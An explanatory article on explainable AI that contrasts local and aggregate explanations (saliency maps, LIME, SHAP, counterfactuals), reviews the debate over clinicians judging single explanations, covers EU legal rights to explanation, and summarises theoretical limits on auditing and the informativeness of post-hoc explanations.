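# Can users judge an AI system's explanation of a single prediction? Individual-level and aggregate-level explainability

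## Explaining one prediction and explaining a model

Explainable AI is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to show people why a model gave a particular output. It is needed because nobody writes down the rules a neural network uses to read an X-ray. The network learns its own rules from examples and stores them as numbers. According to *Methods Overview*, a chapter of an online book on interpretable machine learning, a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, which no human could follow. Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025), in *Explainable AI techniques [2/3]*, a guide from the French data protection authority, reports that about 5,500 papers on explainable AI came out in 2024 and that there is no scientific consensus on what counts as a valid explanation.

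A developer who wants a readable model can train a simple one, such as a short decision tree. Alternatively, they can train whichever model predicts best and then run a separate procedure to explain it. The explanation it produces is called post-hoc. It is local if it explains the prediction for a single input, such as a patient's scan or a loan application, and global if it describes how the model behaves across all or many inputs.

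### The main forms

For image classifiers, the best-known way to explain a single prediction is the saliency map, a heat map over the picture. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed saliency maps from the derivative of the model's score with respect to each pixel, so a pixel counts as important if a tiny change to it would change the score a lot. A saliency map is one kind of feature attribution, an explanation that scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output.

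LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, computes such scores by experiment. It makes many altered copies of the input, deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and records the model's output for each. Then it fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most, and uses the weights as the explanation.

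*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the payout is the difference between the prediction being explained and the model's average prediction. The method reveals the features one at a time, measures how much the expected prediction changes at each step, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order. The resulting scores add up exactly to the difference.

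A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the result, without dividing credit among the inputs. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that turns down an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000.

Language models can also write reasons in prose. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes free-text rationales from chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers. Chain-of-thought is therefore not strictly post-hoc, though people often read it as an explanation.

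### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can be convincing but wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses "faithfulness" for how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning and "plausibility" for how convincing it is to people. The paper illustrates the difference with an imaginary system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the model got its answer, yet they lead users to accept the right answers and distrust the wrong ones.

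The case is artificial, since building such a system would require knowing in advance which answers were wrong, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a milder version can arise by accident. If explanations happen to look slightly better when the model is correct, users will perform slightly better with them, whether or not the explanations reflect how the model reached its answers. Better decisions therefore don't prove that explanations are faithful. Sun calls usefulness to the person "utility" and treats it as a third property that needs its own measurement.

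Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies the model, so the two will always diverge on some inputs. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or even for a single input.

### Four patients

A model small enough to check by hand shows how local and global explanations relate. It computes a risk score as 0.5 × glucose + 0.2 × BMI (body mass index), with both measurements standardised so that their averages are zero. The average score is then zero as well. For a weighted sum like this one, Lundberg and Lee show that SHAP shrinks to a single line, provided the calculation treats the features as independent of one another:

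contribution of a feature = weight × (patient's value − average value)

Since the averages are zero, each contribution is simply the weight times the value.

| Patient | Glucose | BMI | Contribution of glucose | Contribution of BMI | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | +1.0 | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| B | −2 | −1 | −1.0 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| D | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
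| Mean absolute contribution | | | 0.5 | 0.2 | |

Each patient's row is a local explanation. The bottom row is a global explanation, which averages each column after the minus signs are removed. With the signs left in, the contributions would cancel to zero. The average is (1.0 + 1.0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5 for glucose and (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.2 for BMI, so glucose ranks first.

For patients C and D, however, glucose contributed nothing, and BMI accounts for all of the difference between their scores and the average. A doctor who knew only the ranking and assumed that glucose had raised patient C's score would be wrong, even though the model is fully known and the local explanations and their average are all exact.

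Developers often use this kind of average. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten developers with experience using explanation tools, and all used rankings by mean absolute contribution somewhere in their work. Some complained that the ranking understates the importance of features that are rare but powerful when present. Okeson and colleagues add that using a single summary number to interpret an individual's case can lead to the ecological fallacy, which means inferring facts about a person from facts about a group.

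The same effect occurs in real models. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (*Explainable AI for Trees*, 2019) modelled the risk of death from 79 measurements on 14,407 people in the United States. Many medical tests contributed almost nothing to the predicted risk for most people but a large amount for a few, so a measurement that ranked low overall could be extremely important for a particular person.

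Inferring how the model works from one patient's explanation is no safer. Patient C's explanation carries no information about how the model treats glucose, because any weight times zero is zero. If the weight were −0.5, a gross error that would lower the risk score of people with high blood sugar, patient C's doctor would see exactly the same explanation. Patient C would not be harmed, since the score would also be the same, but only explanations for patients like A and B could reveal the error. Pooling explanations across patients can reveal it too, depending on how it is done. The ranking would miss the error even with patients like A and B included, because it discards the signs and glucose would still come out at 0.5. A plot of every patient's glucose contribution against their glucose reading, one of the displays that Lundberg and colleagues build from local explanations, would expose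 it.

### Four questions in one

Disputes over whether explanations "work" tend to slide between four different contrasts.

One distinction is whether an explanation covers a single prediction or the whole model. The boundary is less sharp than the terms "local" and "global" suggest, because people combine local explanations into global ones, as with the average in the table. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021) describes a more gradual route, from single cases to groups of similar cases and then to the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues use an algorithm to pick a few representative cases for a person to read.

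An explanation's purpose is a separate matter. In individual-level use, someone consults an explanation to decide what to do about the case it describes. Wachter and colleagues set out three aims for people subject to automated decisions, all of them individual-level: to understand the decision, to contest it, or to learn what would lead to a better one next time. In aggregate-level use, someone studies explanations of many cases to learn about, debug or audit the model. Local explanations can serve either purpose, and people can easily mistake evidence for one use as evidence for the other.

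In a well-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Snow was a spurious feature, one that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real bearing on it. The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten of the classifier's predictions, first without explanations and then with ones that marked the influential parts of each picture. The number of students who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named snow as a possible factor rose from 12 to 25. Every explanation was local, but the students were judging whether the model would work well in the real world. Their answers are therefore evidence for aggregate-level use, though the study was small and the researchers had planted the fault. The experiment does not show whether a student could look at one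 marked photograph and decide whether to believe that prediction.

*On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey of explanation methods for language models, assigns local explanations to physicians and customers, who care about the decision in front of them, and global ones mostly to scientists and business decision-makers, with developers needing either, depending on the task. These users also differ in what they can check, since a developer can rerun the model on altered inputs and compare thousands of cases, while a doctor in a clinic usually has one patient and one explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that no one, including developers, can judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

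A doctor can still judge whether the stated reasons are medically sound. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, suggest that knowing a method singled out a patient's BMI and glucose may be enough for a clinician to consider whether the output is sensible. But this check depends on how faithful the explanation is to the model, which the doctor has to take on trust. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, list three things that must all go right: the model has to predict accurately, the method has to explain it faithfully in a way that meets the user's needs, and the user has to understand the result and use it properly. A user cannot tell from an odd-looking explanation which of these went wrong.

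Finally, explanations can help users on average but mislead them in individual cases. Suppose doctors diagnose 75 of 100 patients correctly without explanations and 80 with them. The gain of five could come from 12 patients whose diagnoses changed from wrong to right and 7 whose diagnoses changed from right to wrong. The net gain matters to a hospital deciding whether to buy the system. But a doctor with one patient needs to know whether today's explanation will correct a mistake or cause one, and the average can't be used to determine that.

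Two claims remain to be tested. The first is that users cannot judge a single explanation. According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi and colleagues argue that users too often cannot tell whether an explanation is sensible for the case at hand and fall back on intuition. This claim would be doubtful if people could reliably tell sound explanations from unsound ones in individual cases and made better decisions as a result. The second claim is that explanations are still useful in aggregate. This does not follow from the weakness of single explanations, so it needs separate evidence that people who pool explanations find real faults in models that they would otherwise have missed.

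## The argument that users cannot judge a single explanation, and the replies

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam, The Lancet Digital Health, 2021) criticised the use of explanations for individual patients. According to Cinà and colleagues, the paper found that explanations can help in the general case but not in the specific one. MIT News, summarising a Fortune article on a study that Ghassemi co-wrote, likewise reports that explanation techniques can give a broad picture of how a system works but are unreliable or superficial for individual decisions.

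The argument has four steps. Holm's *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (2023) draws on the 2021 paper to set out the first three for heat maps, and Cinà and colleagues report the fourth, which is the conclusion.

1. A heat map marks where the model found something important, without showing what it found there or why it mattered. Holm calls this the interpretability gap.
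2. The doctor has to supply the missing reason, and does so by intuition.
3. People tend to confirm what they already believe, so the doctor will probably assume that the model responded to whatever the doctor finds important in the same spot.
4. A doctor's approval of one explanation is therefore weak evidence that the prediction is sound.

Suppose a model predicts pneumonia and the heat map highlights the lower right lung. The radiologist sees a cloudy patch there and approves. But the model may have responded either to the cloudiness or to a tube that staff had put in because the patient was already under treatment. The map would look the same in both cases, so even if it were perfectly faithful to the model, the radiologist would have to guess which one the model had used.

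Ghassemi worries that people may trust the AI system too much after the guess. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report of a talk Ghassemi gave in September 2020, names two situations in which people overtrust AI systems: when they believe the machine can do something they cannot, and when they expect it to reduce a risk. Both are common in emergency and intensive care, and Ghassemi argued that explanations could make overtrust worse. Professional scepticism may offer little protection. In Ghassemi's research, experts rated advice as less reliable when they thought it came from an AI, but they were as likely as novices to base their final decision on it.

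### The missing reason

Grote (2023) writes in *The Allure of Simplicity* that saliency maps "tell clinicians where to look but not what to see". Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Semantic match* with an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. A classifier labels a photograph of a dog as a Siberian husky, and a heat map of the evidence for that label covers the snout and a paw. A second heat map, showing the evidence for the label "transverse flute", looks almost identical. The first map on its own would have persuaded most people that the model had recognised a dog.

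Heat maps also do not show whether the marked features matter on their own or only in combination, as *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review of the field, points out. The review acknowledges that people can misinterpret heat maps.

*Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) is more hopeful, arguing that a heat map can answer a "why" question if the marked pixels together look like a recognisable feature of the world. But the pixels in the flute map looked like a dog's snout. Viewers can judge a map only by what the pixels resemble, and the critics object that this resemblance misleads them.

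Holm suggests adding text to the heat map to name the features that were significant in the model's prediction. This would help if the text were faithful. If it named the wrong feature, the doctor would have a fluent but false reason where the heat map alone gave none, and would be less likely to notice that the real reason was missing.

Cinà and colleagues reply that the criticism applies mostly to certain kinds of data. In an image, only patterns of pixels have meaning, not single pixels. When a heat map marks an area where a doctor sees a kidney, the doctor cannot know whether the model also picked out the kidney or responded to something spurious in the same place. By contrast, each entry in a health record, such as BMI or glucose, has a meaning before any model uses it.

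### Whether a clear name is enough

This reply removes the doubt about what a score refers to, but the doctor also needs to know whether the model used that feature sensibly. *Semantic match*, where the group first made the argument, concedes this with an example in which an explanation marks systolic blood pressure as the main factor raising a patient's risk. Any trained user knows what systolic blood pressure is, but according to the paper, this has nothing to do with whether the level of importance is sensible.

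The clinician has to judge that, and sometimes can. In the paper's example, a clinician might know that the high reading is a by-product of medication they can control, and so discount the risk score. The clinician can do this because they know something about the patient that the risk score does not reflect. The example resembles a real product, Pacmed Critical, which predicts complications after patients leave intensive care and lists the main factors behind each score. Giovanni Cinà was affiliated with the company that makes it.

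A well-known case shows that a clearly named feature can still mislead. Dalhousie University's teaching materials, *Responsible AI*, describe a 2015 study by Caruana and colleagues in which a model of deaths from pneumonia treated asthma as lowering the risk. The model was simple enough for clinicians to see how each factor affected the score without a post-hoc explanation, and the meaning of "asthma" was clear. The effect made no clinical sense, but patients with asthma often receive faster and more intensive care, which would explain why fewer of them died. If a hospital had used the scores to decide who could safely go home, it would have withdrawn the care that kept asthma patients' scores low.

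The case gives some support to Cinà and colleagues, because a doctor who saw "asthma: lowers risk" beside one patient's score would have good reason to stop and think. A heat map offers no comparable warning. But the fault was visible only because it contradicted medical knowledge. A hospital might instead record a certain blood test only for its sickest patients, and the model might learn to treat any recorded value as a danger sign. If doctors already associated the test with serious illness, the explanation would seem medically sound, and clear feature names would do much less to help them notice the fault.

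*Semantic match* acknowledges that patterns matter in health records too. Two measures of kidney function, eGFR and serum creatinine, can together indicate a stage of kidney damage that neither entry shows on its own. If a model relies on the combination, separate scores for the two entries leave the doctor to work out the pattern, much as separate scores for pixels do. The paper places text and time series between images and tables, because a word has its own meaning but also depends on its context.

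### Ersatz understanding

Even a clearly named feature does not help users if it did not drive the prediction. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) base their criticism on this possibility in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*. They describe post-hoc explanation as a second algorithm that learns to imitate the original model's outputs. A perfect imitation would be the original model again, so the copy must differ from it somewhere, and the reasons it gives are "not necessarily the actual reasons". Users then believe they understand the model better when they do not, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding".

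Their description fits some methods better than others. LIME does fit a simple model to the outputs of a complex one. The saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues are derivatives computed from the model itself, so they are accurate about what they measure, and the problem is how people interpret them.

Holm replies with an analogy to the ideal gas law. The law falsely assumes that molecules take up no space and do not attract one another, but it still explains why the pressure in a sealed container of gas rises when the gas is heated. A simplified account of a model might explain its behaviour in the same way. The analogy is a good reply to the claim that an approximation can never explain. However, physicists know when the gas law breaks down, while a doctor looking at one explanation does not know when the method that produced it does. Holm accepts that explanation methods do not yet meet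 the standard of validated scientific models, but thinks it is premature to assume that they never will.

Babic and colleagues make an exception for research. Someone trying to improve a model may benefit from many different approximations of it, because each suggests a hypothesis to test. Like Ghassemi, they object mainly to individual-level use. A researcher who gets a misleading explanation wastes an experiment, whereas a doctor may act on the explanation before anyone has tested it.

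### Filling the gap by intuition

Some clinicians judge heat maps in the way critics fear. In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, one doctor found heat maps useful for checking whether the model and clinicians focused on the same area. Another participant doubted that this was useful, since models do not necessarily interpret images as doctors do. Grote similarly argues that a clinician may be unable to tell whether an unexpected region on a map is an artefact or a meaningful pattern that people have so far missed. Even a match may be a coincidence, so the comparison is a limited check on the model.

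Babic and colleagues add that people turn explanations into stories, a habit called the narrative fallacy. They cite the long history of medical practices that doctors adopted and later found useless or harmful.

Cinà and colleagues accept that users are biased, but they recommend training users rather than giving up on explanations. They argue that researchers often misunderstand *p*-values, yet nobody concludes that science should abandon significance tests. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because a teacher can explain the correct interpretation of a *p*-value. The correct interpretation of a heat map over a kidney depends on what the model responded to, which the teacher doesn't know either. Training can teach doctors to be cautious, but it can't tell them what the model responded to.

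### Testing an interpretation on many inputs

A better remedy is to check the interpretation. *Semantic match* proposed two questions for this. If someone thinks an explanation shows the model relying on a dog's tail, the first question is whether other pictures with similar explanations also have their tails marked. The second is whether other pictures with tails produce similar explanations. *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues, 2023) turned these questions into a procedure.

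The user first writes the interpretation as a hypothesis of the form "if A, then B", where A is the condition an input must meet and B is what its explanation should then look like. In the paper's example, a model sorts photographs of roads into safe and dangerous. A might be that the photograph contains both a pedestrian and a zebra crossing, and B that at least 80% of the total contribution falls inside a box around the crossing.

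Next, the user defines a distance between explanations that reflects the hypothesis. Here it can be the difference between the shares of contribution that fall on the crossing in two photographs. The user then picks a photograph that fits the hypothesis as a reference and measures how far the others are from it. With invented figures for six photographs, all of which meet condition A, the result might look like this:

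| Photograph | Share on the crossing | Meets condition B | Distance from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 85% | yes | – |
| 1 | 82% | yes | 3 points |
| 2 | 88% | yes | 3 points |
| 3 | 90% | yes | 5 points |
| 4 | 79% | no | 6 points |
| 5 | 30% | no | 55 points |

The simplest score is the proportion of photographs that meet condition B, here four out of six. But it treats photographs 4 and 5 alike, although photograph 4 missed the cut-off by one point and photograph 5 has a completely different explanation. The procedure therefore adds two measures. The median distance from the reference, here 5 points, shows whether the explanations resemble one another. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen photograph that fits the hypothesis is closer to the reference than one that does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and the AUC for the table is a perfect 1. Since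 the results depend on which photograph serves as the reference, the user can repeat the calculation with others.

The researchers tried this procedure on two language models that answer questions about a passage of text. They had trained one only on passages with the answer in the first sentence, and knew that it was biased towards that sentence. The procedure distinguished the two models because the biased model's explanations consistently gave the first sentence a large share of the contribution, while that share varied widely in the other model's explanations.

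In another test, a model had to decide whether a red shape was big or small compared with the shapes around it. It was right 91.5% of the time. Only the red shape and the biggest and smallest shapes in the picture should have affected the answer, but the explanations, which came from SHAP, tended to give these shapes less than half of the total contribution. The researchers concluded that the model relied on spurious correlations. That is plausible, but the figures would have been the same if SHAP had wrongly spread credit over the background. The paper says that the procedure depends on the explanations being reasonably faithful.

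The results also depend on the choice of distance. In a test on artificial data, the median distance fell from 0.20 to 0.09 once the researchers left out a feature unrelated to the hypothesis. High AUC scores also need careful interpretation. In the test with shapes, the hypotheses and the distance both used the share of contribution on the same objects, so the distance would be expected to separate the cases that fitted from those that did not.

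This procedure uses many other explanations to judge a single one. Someone with access to the model has to run it in advance on a large set of images, with boxes drawn around the relevant objects. A doctor with one patient could then learn that heat maps like the patient's usually mean that the model relied on the kidney. This is far better than a guess, but it leaves open whether the model did so for this patient. Relying on the procedure is also a concession to the critics, because the doctor did not learn this by looking at the explanation.

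### How much one approval is worth

The critics' conclusion is about the strength of evidence, which an example can illustrate. Suppose a model is right for 80 patients out of 100, and a doctor approves 90% of the explanations when the prediction is right and 80% when it is wrong. The doctor then approves 72 correct predictions and 16 wrong ones. Of these 88 approved predictions, 82% are correct, so approval raises the doctor's confidence by only two percentage points from the original 80%.

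If the same doctor approved only 20% of the explanations that came with wrong predictions, 72 of the 76 approved predictions (95%) would be correct. The dispute therefore depends on how often users approve an explanation when the prediction is wrong. Approval would be much stronger evidence that the prediction was correct if, for example, the explanation pointed to a fracture that the doctor could then see.

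Users' reports of satisfaction do not supply this number. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports that in 86.7% of evaluations, experts reported more trust after seeing heat maps, and that in 74.7% of cases, the regions they identified aligned strongly with the model's. The paper warns that such agreement cannot show that the maps are faithful. The two percentages also do not show how often trust rose when the model was wrong.

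The same arithmetic shows why a rejection can be more informative than an approval. In the first example the doctor rejects 12 explanations, 8 for correct predictions and 4 for wrong ones, so a rejected prediction is correct only 67% of the time, a fall of 13 points. This fits another of Cinà and colleagues' replies, that users who check the reasons behind single predictions can find and report problems that affect the whole model. One doctor's objection may well be mistaken, but if fifty doctors object to the same factor, the developer has reason to investigate it. However, this uses individual explanations for an aggregate-level purpose, and someone has to collect the objections. It would also miss any fault that looked reasonable to every doctor who saw it.

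Cinà and colleagues add that clinicians rarely rely on an explanation alone. Doctors are used to weighing conflicting results, such as a CT scan that appears to show an infection when blood tests show no sign of one, and they can weigh an explanation in the same way. This is a fair description of medical work, and other evidence does protect patients from a bad prediction. But an explanation comes from the same model as the prediction, so a doctor who treats a prediction of pneumonia and a plausible explanation for it as two findings may be counting one finding twice.

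Ghassemi and colleagues want doctors to rely instead on rigorous validation, which means testing a system on many different populations to show that it improves patients' health. Holm notes that supporters of this view compare AI systems to drugs, which doctors prescribe on the basis of trials even when nobody knows how they work. Grote replies that good overall performance may not show whether a system is reliable in a particular case. That is correct, but the same difficulty applies to explanations. In the example above, the doctor gets the 80% figure from validation, and the question is whether an explanation can improve on it. In a 2020 talk, Ghassemi proposed a different kind of help, warning doctors when a model is likely to be wrong, perhaps because its training data came from a different population. Babic and colleagues suggest letting users change the inputs and see how the output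 changes.

### Reasons owed to one person

Another defence of single explanations is that people are owed reasons for decisions that affect them, whether or not the explanations improve those decisions. We expect a banker to explain why they reject a loan, as *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* observes, and a physician to explain why they stop a treatment. The loan applicant is entitled to the reasons for their own refusal, which a description of how the bank's model treats customers on average does not provide. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a review of the arguments about AI decision support, found a common view that the need for an explanation grows with the consequences of the decision.

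Holm makes a similar case for patients. In a hypothetical case, an AI system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and puts removing both breasts first. Her doctor can tell her that the system is accurate and list the side effects, but cannot say why this option ranks above the others. Holm argues that she then lacks something she needs in order to share in the decision, however well the hospital has validated the system.

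Even Babic and colleagues accept part of this argument. If a hospital used predictions of kidney damage to decide who got one of a few dialysis machines, they would want the rules to be open from the start, even if that made the predictions less accurate. But they would use a model that people can read directly, without a post-hoc explanation. The argument from entitlement establishes that people are owed reasons, but not that a post-hoc method can deliver them. An applicant who receives an unfaithful explanation may spend months contesting a factor that played no part in the refusal. On the other hand, applicants know their own circumstances better than any doctor knows a model. An applicant who earns £45,000 can see the error if the explanation lists an income of £30,000.

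European law has moved towards requiring such reasons. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right under Article 15 to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. Under Article 22 they can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. An explicit right to an explanation appears only in a recital, part of the law's preamble, and scholars have long argued over whether the right exists (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025, *The explanation dialogues*).

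The EU's Court of Justice settled much of this on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. This wording suggests that a merely plausible explanation would fall short. The explanation also has to be intelligible, so a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator has to weigh the competing interests.

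Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that significantly affect a person and rest on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. It does not cover most software that reads medical scans, because the Act regulates such software as a medical device, under a separate list. When the Act was adopted in 2024, Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing many of the rules for high-risk systems, including the rules that define such systems. This put in doubt when the right would take effect in practice.

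Whether existing methods can satisfy such laws is uncertain. State and colleagues showed legal experts several explanations of an automated credit decision, including SHAP scores for single decisions and averages of those scores for the whole system. They collected nine questionnaires and held six interviews, so the results are suggestive at best. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers could not say that any one method complied with the GDPR. The experts cared most about whether an explanation helped people to exercise their rights. A ranking averaged over all of a bank's customers would do little to help an applicant with that. However, an applicant who suspected discrimination would also need evidence about other customers, because one explanation cannot show that the bank treats two groups differently.

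## Mathematical limits on what one explanation or many can show

Refused applicants who suspect a bank of discrimination could pool their applications, the bank's decisions and the explanations they received, and might then work out whether the explanations were true. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculated how many cases such a group would need. They assume that the applicants have no reason to trust the bank, which controls both the model and the explanation method and could invent explanations to make itself look fair. The auditor, who may be a regulator or the applicants themselves, sees a random sample of cases with their decisions and explanations but cannot run the model.

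### Checking explanations against other people's cases

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define a local explanation as a region around the case plus a simple rule that should match the model throughout that region. Anchors, a later method from the inventors of LIME, produces explanations of this form. For example, an anchor might be the rule that the bank refuses anyone who earns under £32,000 and has missed two payments. The two conditions define the region, and the rule gives everyone in it the same result. LIME and saliency maps based on derivatives similarly treat the model as a weighted sum near the case, but they don't specify the region.

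The local loss of an explanation is the share of people in its region for whom the rule and the model disagree. If 200 applicants meet the rule's two conditions for denial and the bank approved 30 of them, the loss is 15%. The auditor picks a limit, say 10%, and estimates the share of all explanations with a loss at or above it. An average loss would be less useful because it would not distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones.

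An explanation whose region contained only the applicant would have no loss, but it would merely repeat the decision, so the size of the regions also matters. Locality is the share of the population in the smallest region the method produces. An auditor can test a rule only on other people in its region. If the region covers one applicant in 1,000, finding 30 people in it will take a sample of about 30,000. The amount of data needed is roughly proportional to 1/locality.

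The paper's main theorem shows that an auditor cannot, in general, manage with less data by combining weak evidence, such as one person from each of many regions. For any auditing procedure, there is a model and a set of anchor-like explanations for which a few people per region reveal nothing about how good the explanations are. In such a case, if the sample is much smaller than 1/locality, the auditor's estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time. The paper also describes a procedure that succeeds with a sample proportional to 1/locality, by testing explanations from one part of the sample on people from the other.

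The theorem covers models with yes-or-no outputs and data in which at least one feature varies continuously, as body weight does. It also assumes that the auditor wants an estimate accurate to about two percentage points and that the smallest region is tiny. These conditions are easy to meet. More importantly, the theorem proves only that a hard case exists for every auditor. Many models may be easier to audit, but an auditor who cannot look inside the model has no guarantee that theirs is one of them.

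### Three spheres

In practice, the amount of data this requires depends on how small the regions are. In an example from the same paper, the data lie on three concentric spheres, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. With only two features, the spheres are rings on a flat page. Suppose someone explains the answer for a point on the outer ring by drawing a straight line nearby, with one answer on each side. A straight line cannot follow the curves of the rings across a large region, so the region must be small, and it then contains few other points.

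Extra features make this trade-off much worse, because the share of a sphere's surface near any one point shrinks exponentially as dimensions are added. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that with *d* features, any such linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere either is wrong on at least 1/6 of its region or covers at most 3^(1−*d*) of the data. That limit is a third of the data with two features and about one point in 3.5 billion with 21. Finding 30 people in a region that small would take a sample of more than 100 billion.

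Twenty-one features is a modest number for a credit application or a health record. But the example is artificial, since the gaps between the spheres depend on the number of features, and real data may allow larger regions. For images, the paper argues informally that a saliency map is so specific to its image that the rule it implies would work on almost no other natural image. The outlook is better for tables with few features, where Anchors is designed to look for large regions. The theorem does not apply to SHAP, because nobody can say which region or rule its scores correspond to.

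An auditor who can trust the provider may need far less data. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) assume that the provider answers truthfully, that the auditor can choose the inputs, and that the auditor knows the model is linear, meaning it compares a weighted sum of the features with a cut-off. The auditor can then tell whether a feature matters from a single counterfactual, provided it is the closest input with a different result. The shortest route to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, and moving in that direction changes each feature in proportion to its weight. If the closest counterfactual leaves the applicant's postcode unchanged, the postcode has a weight of zero. Without explanations, the number of queries the auditor needs grows with the number of features. Anchors don't reduce this number in the worst case, although they reduced it considerably in experiments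 on standard datasets.

### What a true explanation rules out

The single counterfactual is enough only because the auditor already knows that the model is linear. Günther, Szabados and colleagues study how much such knowledge matters in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2026; revised in November). They assume an honest provider and exactly calculated explanations, and ask whether a user learns anything from the explanation that the prediction did not already reveal.

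The user starts with a set of models they consider possible, such as all decision trees. The prediction eliminates every model that would have given this case a different output. The explanation then eliminates the models that would have produced a different explanation. The explanation is informative if, for some random sample of other cases, it rules out at least one combination of outputs that was still possible before the user saw it.

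Suppose a model has one feature, and at 0 its output is 0 and its gradient is 2, meaning that the output is rising there at a rate of 2 per unit of the feature. A user who knows that the model is a straight line can conclude that its output at 3 is 6. But if the user knows only that the model is a smooth curve, the output at 3 could be any number, because the curve may bend immediately after 0.

Being informative is a stronger requirement than being faithful. An explanation that only repeats the model's output is perfectly faithful but adds nothing to the prediction. The main results for tabular data follow.

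| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the user knows the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, or any polynomial | a function with a limited gradient that changes at a limited rate |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | a tree of any depth |
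| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |
| Closest counterfactual | – | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

SHAP fails for deep trees because a patient's scores depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with the patient, such as the same glucose reading combined with someone else's BMI. A deep enough tree can keep both unchanged and still give any output for other people. This is true even if the model is a sum of separate trees, one for each feature, in which case SHAP recovers every feature's contribution exactly. A doctor may learn correctly that a glucose reading of 7.1 raised the score by 0.2 and still be unable to conclude anything about a reading of 7.2. The proof assumes that features vary continuously, so that two patients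 almost never share an exact value, and therefore does not cover records full of rounded ages and yes-or-no entries.

Counterfactuals fail for a simpler reason. An applicant who learns that the bank would have approved the loan at an income of £45,000 has learned the result at one point, and a sufficiently erratic model could still refuse the same applicant at £46,000. If the counterfactual is the closest possible one, the applicant also learns the result for a whole region, because no smaller change would have altered it. But the search methods used in practice do not guarantee finding the closest one.

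The positive results are modest too, because an explanation counts as informative if it excludes even one pattern of outputs on a sample that has some chance of arising. For trees, the proofs use samples with roughly as many cases as the tree has end points, which can be more than a million for a tree with 20 levels. Günther and colleagues recommend giving users additional facts with the explanation, such as a limit on the model's complexity or a guarantee that the gradient is stable around the case. They regard informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

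### Many true explanations

Günther and colleagues prove that for these complex kinds of model, any finite number of explanations remains uninformative, with one exception. A gradient, for example, depends only on how the model behaves in a tiny neighbourhood of its own case. A flexible model can match a thousand gradients in such neighbourhoods and still behave in any way elsewhere. Another randomly chosen case will almost certainly differ from those thousand, so the neighbourhoods can be made small enough to exclude it. Similar arguments work for the other methods.

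Overlapping anchors are the exception. Suppose one anchor covers 2% of applicants, and the bank refuses half of them. A larger anchor covers the same people plus another 1% of applicants, and the bank refuses two-thirds of this larger group. The bank has then refused 2% of all applicants under the larger anchor, and only 1% under the smaller one, so it must have refused everyone in the additional group. Two anchors that each have exceptions can therefore together imply a rule without exceptions.

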